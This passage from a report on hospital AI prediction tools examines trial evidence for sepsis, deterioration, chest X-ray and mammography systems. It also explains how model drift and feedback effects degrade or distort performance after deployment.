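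### Designs meant to help

A hospital can have a central team screen the alerts. Duke's Sepsis Watch updates its predictions every five minutes and shows high-risk patients on a dashboard. Rapid response nurses watch the dashboard and contact the doctors, so emergency department staff do not have to deal with every alert. Amusa and colleagues report that the share of patients who received the recommended sepsis care within three hours doubled after launch. They also found reports that the nurses were highly engaged, but no published figures for how often the nurses used the dashboard. Other changes at Duke could explain part of the improvement, and a smaller hospital may not have nurses to spare.

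Another option is to send far fewer alerts. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, alerts bedside nurses directly, but each nurse gets an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, or about one every eight shifts for a nurse who works 13 shifts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all the alerts promptly, and adherence to recommended sepsis care rose by five percentage points. Compared with the 86% of alerts ignored at Duke, this suggests that nurses can be the right people to alert if the alerts are rare and the next step is clear.

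A hospital can also make it easier for nurses to bring in someone who can order treatment. One sepsis alert in a surgical intensive care unit let nurses page a doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside. Time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 to 1.6 hours, but the study was small and had no control group.

Tiered alerts start with a mild warning and become more urgent if the risk persists. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a model that gave a first warning a median of six hours before sepsis began and a full alert a median of four hours before. A hospital could send the first to the nurse and the second to a doctor. These results show only that both signals came early enough to be useful, not whether staff responded better to two levels than to one.

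Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER both involved clinicians in the design, and Amusa and colleagues credit this for part of their success. This is plausible, since nurses could have told Google about the lighting and the internet connections before the launch. But both projects also had manageable numbers of alerts and clear roles for staff, so it is impossible to say how much the clinicians' involvement contributed. Amusa and colleagues want randomised comparisons of different ways to deliver predictions. A hospital group could run one by sending the same scores to bedside nurses on some wards and to a central team on others.

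## Do deployed tools improve outcomes for patients?

A tool can speed up one step of a patient's care without making the patient better off. This happened in LungIMPACT, the randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation mentioned earlier, which timed both the step the AI was meant to speed up and the steps after it.

### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

From July 2023 to December 2024, Woznitza and colleagues ran an AI product called qXR on chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts. They randomised days rather than patients. On about half the days, the software alerted radiology staff to every X-ray it classified as abnormal so they could report it first. On the other days it sent no alerts, although staff could still see its markings when they read the X-ray. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

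| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza blames the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment and a clinic slot. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray. Only 477 scans in the trial were done that soon, 241 after X-rays on prioritised days and 236 after X-rays on other days.

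The median wait for a CT is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it includes scans that doctors ordered much later for unrelated reasons. Among patients scanned within 14 days, the median was eight days in both groups. The trial's counts imply that 3.4% of patients on prioritised days had a CT within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on other days. Chance would rarely produce a gap that size in a trial this large, but the share scanned within 14 days was not a planned outcome, and diagnoses came no sooner.

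The researchers had planned to include enough cancer cases to detect a ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a reduction of a few days is still possible.

Because staff could see the AI's markings every day, the trial cannot show whether having the AI is better than not having it. There are signs that it might be. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the AI had judged the X-ray abnormal but the radiology report had called it normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something. Checking every such disagreement would take a lot of work, though. The AI and the report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended action for 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 24%, a figure that includes 1,756 disagreements nobody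 reviewed.)

In an earlier study, some of the same researchers cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days by changing the steps that were unchanged in LungIMPACT. A radiographer reported each X-ray immediately, and patients with suspicious findings could have a CT scan the same day. The study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Woznitza and colleagues also discuss two studies of services before and after they introduced AI for chest X-rays. Time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days in one, and average time to treatment fell from 58 to 51 days in the other. Both services redesigned their pathways at the same time, and one also added a radiologist, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the AI. The government's before-and-after comparison for the NHS programme has the same weakness.

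### Fewer deaths with CONCERN

A trial in the north-eastern United States found a large benefit from CONCERN, a tool that predicts deterioration from the way nurses keep records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires, sometimes before the vital signs change. The model detects these patterns and marks each patient with a green, yellow or red icon on the EHR's patient list, updated hourly. Nurses and doctors both see the icon, which does not interrupt their work. The hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help.

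*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals, half to the CONCERN icon and half to usual care. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems and covered 60,893 hospital stays. The final paper appeared in April 2025. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others. The absolute difference is 0.4 percentage points, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the relative reduction was 36% (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* gives only the relative reduction, which makes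 the effect sound much larger than the absolute difference does.

These rates do not cover every death, which makes them harder to trust than a plain count of all deaths. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, which could be death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there therefore counts as a transfer. This could favour CONCERN, because such transfers were 25% more likely with the icon, even though reducing them was an aim in the trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. In the raw counts, the extra transfers come to about 0.2% of stays, so even if all of those patients had died, they could explain only part of the 0.4-point gap. Sepsis was slightly less common with CONCERN, so it should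 leave fewer deaths uncounted in that group, which would bias the comparison the other way.

Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, and its death rate would look lower than it was. Because patients also moved between units with and without the icon, the researchers dropped their plan to compare units and compared patients instead. They assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, which may not be the unit where staff saw the warning, or would have seen it.

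CONCERN is still the best evidence that a machine-learning warning can reduce deaths on ordinary wards. But a 36% reduction is surprisingly large for an icon that staff were free to ignore, and the true effect may well be smaller.

### AI in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening avoids many of these complications, because the AI takes over part of a job that radiologists already do, and a clinic already exists to see the women they call back. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast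 cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the result met the criterion for non-inferiority. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Gommers acknowledged in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study lacked the statistical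 power to show superiority. If the difference is real, it amounts to about one fewer interval cancer per 4,800 women.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, a familiar problem in screening. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), which is encouraging because we would expect this if the AI had helped to catch dangerous tumours earlier. A screening service that only wants to save radiologists' time already has a good case for using AI in this way.

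Integration may be harder than Kristina Lång, who led the trial, suggests. She told Lund University that the bar to getting started is rather low because a clinic only has to integrate the software into its existing IT systems, but some English trusts spent months connecting their chest X-ray tools.

### Studies without randomisation

Most reported reductions in deaths come from studies with weaker designs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found only nine controlled studies of AI tools in live use in adult medicine, excluding CONCERN. Four reported fewer deaths, and three of those were not randomised.

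A large recent example is RWJBarnabas Health, which runs 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Its EHR recalculates the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score, every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, the software notifies the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients. Mortality fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward, and the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

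After adjusting for risk, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%. The raw odds fell by 24% (from 0.231 ÷ 0.769 = 0.300 to 0.186 ÷ 0.814 = 0.229), so differences between the earlier and later patients accounted for about a quarter of the apparent improvement. Adjustment can only account for differences that the records capture. For instance, if staff began to measure vital signs more often, more patients with mild problems might have briefly crossed the threshold, which would have lowered the death rate of the "high-risk" group without saving anyone.

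The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts inside the EHR, and the researchers think the benefit came from all the changes together. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* that the health system was also completing its move to Epic's EHR, due to finish in October 2024. A strength of the study is its range of hospitals. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, counts two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three non-teaching ones.

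A smaller study of the same index, Gallo and colleagues' *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a better comparison. At one academic hospital, an alert prompted nurses and doctors to meet and discuss the patient. The study compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups are much alike, but only the first triggers the alert, so this method, called *regression discontinuity*, comes close to randomising them. Among 963 patients near the threshold, the alert cut the combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. Patients may not have been healthier, though, because the meeting could simply have replaced a call to the rapid response team. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold,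 and the sickest patients score well above it.

Researchers can also compare hospitals that have a tool with hospitals still waiting for it. Taj and colleagues describe such a study of the Advance Alert Monitor, which 19 US hospitals introduced in stages. Nurses reviewed the model's hourly scores remotely. Among 43,949 stays in which a patient's score reached the alert level, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower at hospitals with the system (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). This comes to about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. The hospitals did not start in random order, but a new drug or a mild flu season would have affected both groups. In a simple before-and-after study, either could be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

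The evidence for TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins, comes from a much weaker comparison. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that staff at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and that deaths from sepsis were 18% lower. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, researchers compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly with the rest, so the analysis had no group treated without the tool.

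Doctors may confirm an alert sooner when a patient has textbook symptoms than when several other illnesses make sepsis hard to recognise. Patients with several illnesses are probably more likely to die however fast anyone responds. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts sooner and give better care in general. Both would make a fast response look more beneficial than it is, although the bias could run the other way if doctors hurry to the sickest patients. The 18% is the difference between fast and slow responses, so a hospital cannot take it as the effect of installing TREWS. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded a company that develops the software.

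It is hard to get a precise answer from a fairer comparison, as a study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration model in Toronto, shows. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine, where the model's alerts were used, and 8,470 to other medical units, where they were not. The researchers used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in the two groups.

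Suppose, for illustration, that deaths fell from 20 to 15 per 1,000 admissions on wards with alerts and from 20 to 18 on the others. Only 3 of the 5 deaths avoided per 1,000 admissions would be attributed to the alerts, because deaths also fell by 2 on the wards without them. If half the admissions in each group came before the launch, the 95% margin of error on that estimate would be about 7 deaths per 1,000 either way. The actual estimate for CHARTwatch was also too imprecise to show whether the alerts had saved lives.

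### A simple rule with a similar result

Most of these deployments introduced a model and a new way of responding to patients at the same time. The SCREEN trial, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, helps separate their effects because its alert used no machine learning. According to Critical Care Reviews, the EHR alerted nurses and doctors if a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It then guided them through an assessment for sepsis.

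The SCREEN trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and had a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every ward starts without the tool and the wards switch to it in random order. The alerts ran silently in each ward until it switched, so patients with visible alerts tended to arrive later in the trial. On admission, 11.8% of these patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others.

Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients died when alerts were visible and 3.1% when they were not. Adjusting for the time period and other differences gave an estimated 15% reduction in deaths from the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Some adjustment is clearly right because the later patients included more people with COVID-19, but the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well a statistical model removed the effects of the pandemic.

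The change in treatment was modest. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8% when they could not. Lactate tests rose from 10.3% to 14.2%. Signs of harm included adjusted odds that were 24% higher for a cardiac arrest call, 20% higher for new dialysis and 30% higher for *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can cause. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure.

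An older British study also used no risk model. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) connected vital-sign monitors on two ward areas to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263).

| Deployment | What triggers the alert | Comparison group | Difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
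| CONCERN | Model | Units randomised to usual care | 36% lower, counting first events only |
| SCREEN | Three-sign rule | Wards randomised to switch later | 15% lower after adjustment, none before |
| Advance Alert Monitor | Model | Hospitals still waiting | 16% lower |
| New Jersey | Model | Same hospitals earlier | 18% lower odds |
| TREWS | Model | Patients with slower responses | 18% lower |
| CHARTwatch | Model | Other units, before and after | Too imprecise to tell |
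| Subbe and colleagues | Abnormal vital signs | Same wards earlier | 20% lower, unadjusted |

Apart from CONCERN, the models seem to have done about as well as the simple triggers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting someone to the bedside. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the New Jersey study, similarly credits the partnership around the algorithm. But the studies covered different patients and measured deaths in different ways, so the table cannot show that a model adds nothing. A better model might save the same number of lives with half the false alerts, which would matter a great deal to the staff. A hospital could test this by giving all its wards the same response team and randomising them to a simple score or a model, but none of these studies did that.

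### What the successful deployments have in common

The best-supported lesson is that the steps after the prediction need spare capacity. In LungIMPACT, faster reports did not help while patients still had to wait for scans and appointments. The earlier same-day CT study showed that removing those waits could help. The Swedish trial fits this pattern, since women with suspicious mammograms entered a service that had the capacity to follow them up.

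There is also reasonable evidence that an alert tied to a specific task changes what staff do. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or a machine-learning alert that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so either could explain the improvement.

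It is less clear that a hospital needs a formal response. Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on how staff receive and act on alerts as on the model's accuracy. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing very different studies, and CONCERN is an exception. It used a passive icon and added no new rules, yet it reported the largest fall in deaths in the table. Either making other staff aware of a nurse's worry is enough to change care, or something else explains part of that result.

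The result of a small trial can be due to chance, even if the trial is randomised. Kosmidis and colleagues include a trial of a sepsis model in 142 intensive care patients, in which mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the model. If the alert caused the whole difference, it saved one patient in eight, but in a trial this small the difference amounts to only about nine deaths.

Hospitals should also be careful about which results they count as success. In New Jersey, more rapid response calls were part of the plan, whereas Gallo and colleagues counted fewer calls as a benefit. Transfers to intensive care rose with CONCERN while recorded deaths fell. A change in calls or transfers could mean better or worse care, so a hospital also needs to look at deaths or another outcome that matters to patients.

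Several popular explanations for why deployments succeed are still guesses. None of these studies settled the questions that Sepsis Watch and COMPOSER left open, namely who should receive an alert and how much it helps to involve clinicians in the design. It is also unknown how accurate a model has to be before further improvement stops helping patients. A hospital with a slow response team might gain more from hiring another nurse than from using a model with a higher AUROC.

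## What makes a model worse after it goes live?

A model's predictions can get worse after it goes live, even if its code stays the same, because the hospital's patients, treatments or equipment have changed. A model can also appear to get worse when staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted, because those warnings later look like false alarms.

### Kinds of drift

Let X stand for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) is how often each combination of inputs occurs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y given X) is the risk for patients with a particular set of inputs. A risk model estimates P(Y given X) from data on past patients.

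| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(X), the mix of patients | The risk for patients with given inputs | A hospital opens a ward for older patients |
| Prevalence drift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | The typical inputs of patients with the outcome, and of those without it | An epidemic doubles the number of patients with pneumonia |
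| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the risk for patients with given inputs | The mix of patients | A new treatment halves deaths among patients with the same test results |

Covariate drift, such as a change in patients' ages, may do no harm. If a model estimates risk correctly at every age, its predictions will also be correct for a new ward of older patients. But if the training data included few people over 85, its predictions for them may be poor. The AUROC can rise or fall as the mix of patients changes, because some groups are harder to rank by risk than others, as the Boston test of Epic's second sepsis model showed.

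Prevalence drift changes PPV and calibration even when sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. For example, if the tool in the first section still flags 80% of the patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who do not, its PPV will fall if deterioration becomes less common and rise if it becomes more common.

| Deteriorations per 1,000 patients | PPV | Actual risk of patients whom the tool gives a 20% risk |
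|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17% | 11% |
| 50 | 30% | 20% |
| 100 | 47% | 35% |

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and a group of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% contains 20 who deteriorate and 80 who do not. If deteriorations double, the number of patients who do not deteriorate falls from 950 to 900 per 1,000. The patients with that score then include 40 who deteriorate and 80 × 900 ÷ 950 = 75.8 who do not. Their actual risk is 40 ÷ 115.8, or about 35%, but the model still predicts 20%. A larger share of alerts is now correct, but the risk estimates are too low.

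Pure prevalence drift is fairly easy to repair because it multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor, so the hospital only has to adjust the model's baseline risk. Concept drift can change how much each input matters, in which case someone has to retrain the model.

### Changes in equipment, records and use

AI imaging tools can fail after an upgrade to other software. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography system. The upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the images. The AI's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all mammograms. Setting a new alert threshold for the upgraded software brought the recall rate back to normal.

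An update to the AI itself can have a similar effect. In the College's second case, a hospital compared two versions of a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. If a patient was scanned before and after the update, a nodule might seem to have grown when only the software had changed. The comparison does not show which version was right.

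*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) adds new scanners, new types of MRI scan and new detectors to the list of causes. It also describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic that stopped running because someone had renamed a scan series. A tool that stops is easier to spot than one that keeps running on altered images.

Moving to a new EHR can bring back all the mismatches that engineers fixed during the original installation, since the forms, codes and timing of entries may change together. A new guideline can also change what an input means. If it tells staff to measure lactate in every patient with a suspected infection, a lactate order no longer shows that a doctor is especially worried.

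*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) found a shift of this kind in a Polish registry of 34 intensive care units. The share of patients with recorded hypertension rose from 37.5% to 61.1% over about a decade, although the registry's definitions did not change. In the earliest period, these patients had lower odds of death than other patients (odds ratio 0.85). Later they had higher odds, though high blood pressure itself probably had not become more dangerous. Liberski and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis at first marked relatively well-managed patients, and stopped doing so once most patients had it.

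Some failures occur because staff use a tool on patients it does not suit. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a US warning about software that missed a brain haemorrhage in a child, and research that found it unclear whether 41% of radiology AI devices were suitable for children. In the College's hypothetical example, a tool that prioritises adult head scans does not prioritise a child's. The radiographer sees the bleed but assumes the AI will flag it, and the report comes hours late.

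### Measured declines

The widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields, according to *High Time for Pathology AI*. It is therefore not an estimate of how many clinical tools get worse.

The most direct evidence comes from *Validation is not enough*, which followed four live systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares the models' performance before go-live and from the seventh month onward. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme: they overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

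| What the system predicts | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcomes after a CT or MRI scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened first. In the first six months, the AUROC of the two acute-care systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. The decline was much more strongly associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. The study's single author kept the systems anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether something unusual happened at that organisation.

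*Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of four other models on 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually over two and a half years, most noticeably at one year.

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients, the frequency of many outcomes and the treatments at once. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) mentions a sepsis model that went out of use because the data changed.

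The largest study of the period examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate primary care patients' risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for 7.2 million veterans, using data from each December from 2016 to 2020, and counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk. Performance did not change significantly between 2016 and 2018, but by 2020 the share of high-risk patients who were then admitted or died (the PPV) had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

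Nearly all of this fall in PPV was due to lower prevalence. The share of veterans who were admitted or died dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, while sensitivity stayed at about 48%. Because the score always flags a tenth of patients, the PPV would have fallen to 0.484 × 2.97% ÷ 10% = 14.4% even if sensitivity had not changed. This may be why removing the inputs that had shifted most, such as office visits and telehealth, did not reduce the drift.

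Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. The outcome rate had already fallen from 3.9% to 3.1% in the 90 days after the December 2019 scores, and most of those days came before COVID-19 disrupted US hospitals. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in where veterans received care or in how that care was recorded.

### Studies that found little decline

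In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict at triage whether an emergency patient will need admission. They trained it on visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it without retraining on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the development data.

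However, calibration got worse. The average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, although the first figure is optimistic because it comes from the data used to build the model. The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, and the model's daily forecast of beds was off by 7.4 beds on average. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. The worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave, in early 2022.

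The Polish study found a similar pattern. Liberski and colleagues repeatedly fitted a model to earlier patients and tested it on the next group. The AUROC on the new patients ranged from 0.75 to 0.80, with no downward trend, and the calibration slope stayed close to 1. In the last period, from late 2016 to early 2020, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die in intensive care, and 40.5% did. Adjusting the baseline risk would have corrected most of this error. Because the researchers refitted the model before each test, the results do not show how a ten-year-old model would perform.

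In Catalonia, a model that predicts which patients with depression will later be diagnosed with bipolar disorder also performed almost as well on more recent patients. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* reports a C-statistic, a measure similar to AUROC, of 0.747 for patients from 2010 to 2015 and 0.741 for those from 2016 to 2019.

The evidence that commercial imaging tools remain stable is weaker. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two chest X-ray products on past images at an NHS trust and found that the rates of most findings stayed steady. This does not prove that accuracy stayed steady too, and the team included staff of the company behind the monitoring platform. Over three months, readers at one of the study's two trusts became more likely to accept the AI's output,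 possibly because of automation bias. A hospital's results could therefore get worse even if the software's performance does not change.

The studies that found little decline mostly tested models on past records, where no clinician was acting on the predictions. The Polish dataset also contained only complete records, so late and missing inputs could not affect the model as they would on a ward. The four systems in *Validation is not enough* were exposed to late and missing inputs and to clinicians acting on their predictions, which may be why they declined more.

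Across these studies, predicted risks became inaccurate more readily than the ranking of patients did. Drift is therefore less of a problem for a hospital that uses a score only to decide which patients a pharmacist sees first than for one that treats every patient above a fixed risk.

### The feedback effect

A model can appear to get worse because it works. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, and the alert threshold is 30%.

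1. Without extra treatment, 40 of the 100 would develop septic shock.
2. The alerts prompt early treatment, which halves the risk, so only 20 do.
3. An analyst compares the predicted 40% with the observed 20% and concludes that the model overestimates risk.
4. The hospital retrains the model on these records, and the new version gives similar patients a 20% risk.
5. That is below the threshold, so the next 100 such patients trigger no alert. If staff wait for an alert before treating them, 40 develop septic shock.

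The feedback effect also lowers a model's measured sensitivity. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model affected in this way as a victim of its own success. Suppose the model missed another 10 patients who developed septic shock. It flagged 40 of the 50 patients who would have developed it without extra treatment, a sensitivity of 80%. The records show only 20 of 30, or 67%, because the extra treatment prevented septic shock in 20 of the flagged patients.

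*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimated how large this distortion could be by simulating a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed PPV about 65% below. A true PPV of 40% would look like 14%, and a hospital might abandon a tool that was preventing harm.

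Feedback can also hide harm. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, doctors may withhold it. More of those patients then die, which makes the prediction look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUROC stays high, and that a falling AUROC can be a sign that the model is helping patients.

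### Simulations of retraining and of several models

Vaid and colleagues simulated feedback using records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions in Boston and New York. In one simulation, a model predicted death, some of its correct warnings saved the patient, and the hospital then retrained the model on the altered records. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With the threshold set to keep sensitivity at 90%, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so the model would falsely flag 73 of every 100 patients who would survive, instead of 56. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) puts the relative loss of specificity in the published version of the study at 9% to 39%.

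One assumption may partly explain why so few prevented deaths led to such a large loss. To represent neglect by staff who trusted the model, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly classed as low-risk. These deaths are hard to predict, so keeping sensitivity at 90% means flagging many more patients. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and only a little further, to 41%, when half of them did. But Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect.

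In a second simulation, one model helped staff prevent acute kidney injury, and researchers later trained a new model to predict death. Kidney injury had preceded 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data. If half of the first model's correct warnings worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, although its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

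The third simulation ran both models on the same patients. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other model's prediction out of date. When staff followed 10% of the correct warnings, accuracy hardly changed. When they followed 75%, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. This matters less for a tool that recalculates its scores every few minutes than for one that scores patients once a day.

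### Evidence from real hospitals

Direct evidence of the feedback effect in working hospitals is scarce. In *Validation is not enough*, calibration fell furthest in the two acute-care systems, whose warnings prompted staff to act. That fits the feedback effect, but those systems also had the largest increases in missing data. The share of patients transferred to intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so there is little sign that the warnings prevented many transfers.

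Scotland has a national score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that GPs could already see version 3 of the score when researchers developed version 4. Some patients may have avoided admission because a GP acted on the old score, and their records would lead the new version to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

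The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the example of 100 patients, because few tools halve the risk of the outcome they predict. The Advance Alert Monitor, one of the better-supported tools in the previous section, was associated with a 16% lower risk of death. A reduction of that size would turn 40 expected outcomes into about 34. That gap could easily arise by chance among 100 patients, but it would still bias a model retrained on thousands of them.

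Retraining improved the Perth model but made the simulated ones worse. Nobody had acted on the Perth predictions, and a forecast of bed numbers would be unlikely to change whether a patient needs admission. Retraining is riskier for a sepsis or deterioration model, which is meant to change the outcome it predicts. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove the signals that made a tool useful.

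Vaid and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding an input that shows whether staff acted on an earlier prediction, and by leaving patients out of the new training data if staff had done so. Neither method fully restored performance. Both require a record of which predictions staff acted on, and a hospital without one might have to exclude every patient the model flagged. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to promptly start tracking cases where staff act on a prediction.

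## How can a hospital tell that a model is failing?

Software can report within minutes that a model has stopped running, but a hospital may wait months to learn that its predictions have become less accurate. The table lists four kinds of check, starting with the one that needs the least information.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System checks | Software logs | Crashes, late or missing inputs | Wrong values that look normal | Minutes to a day |
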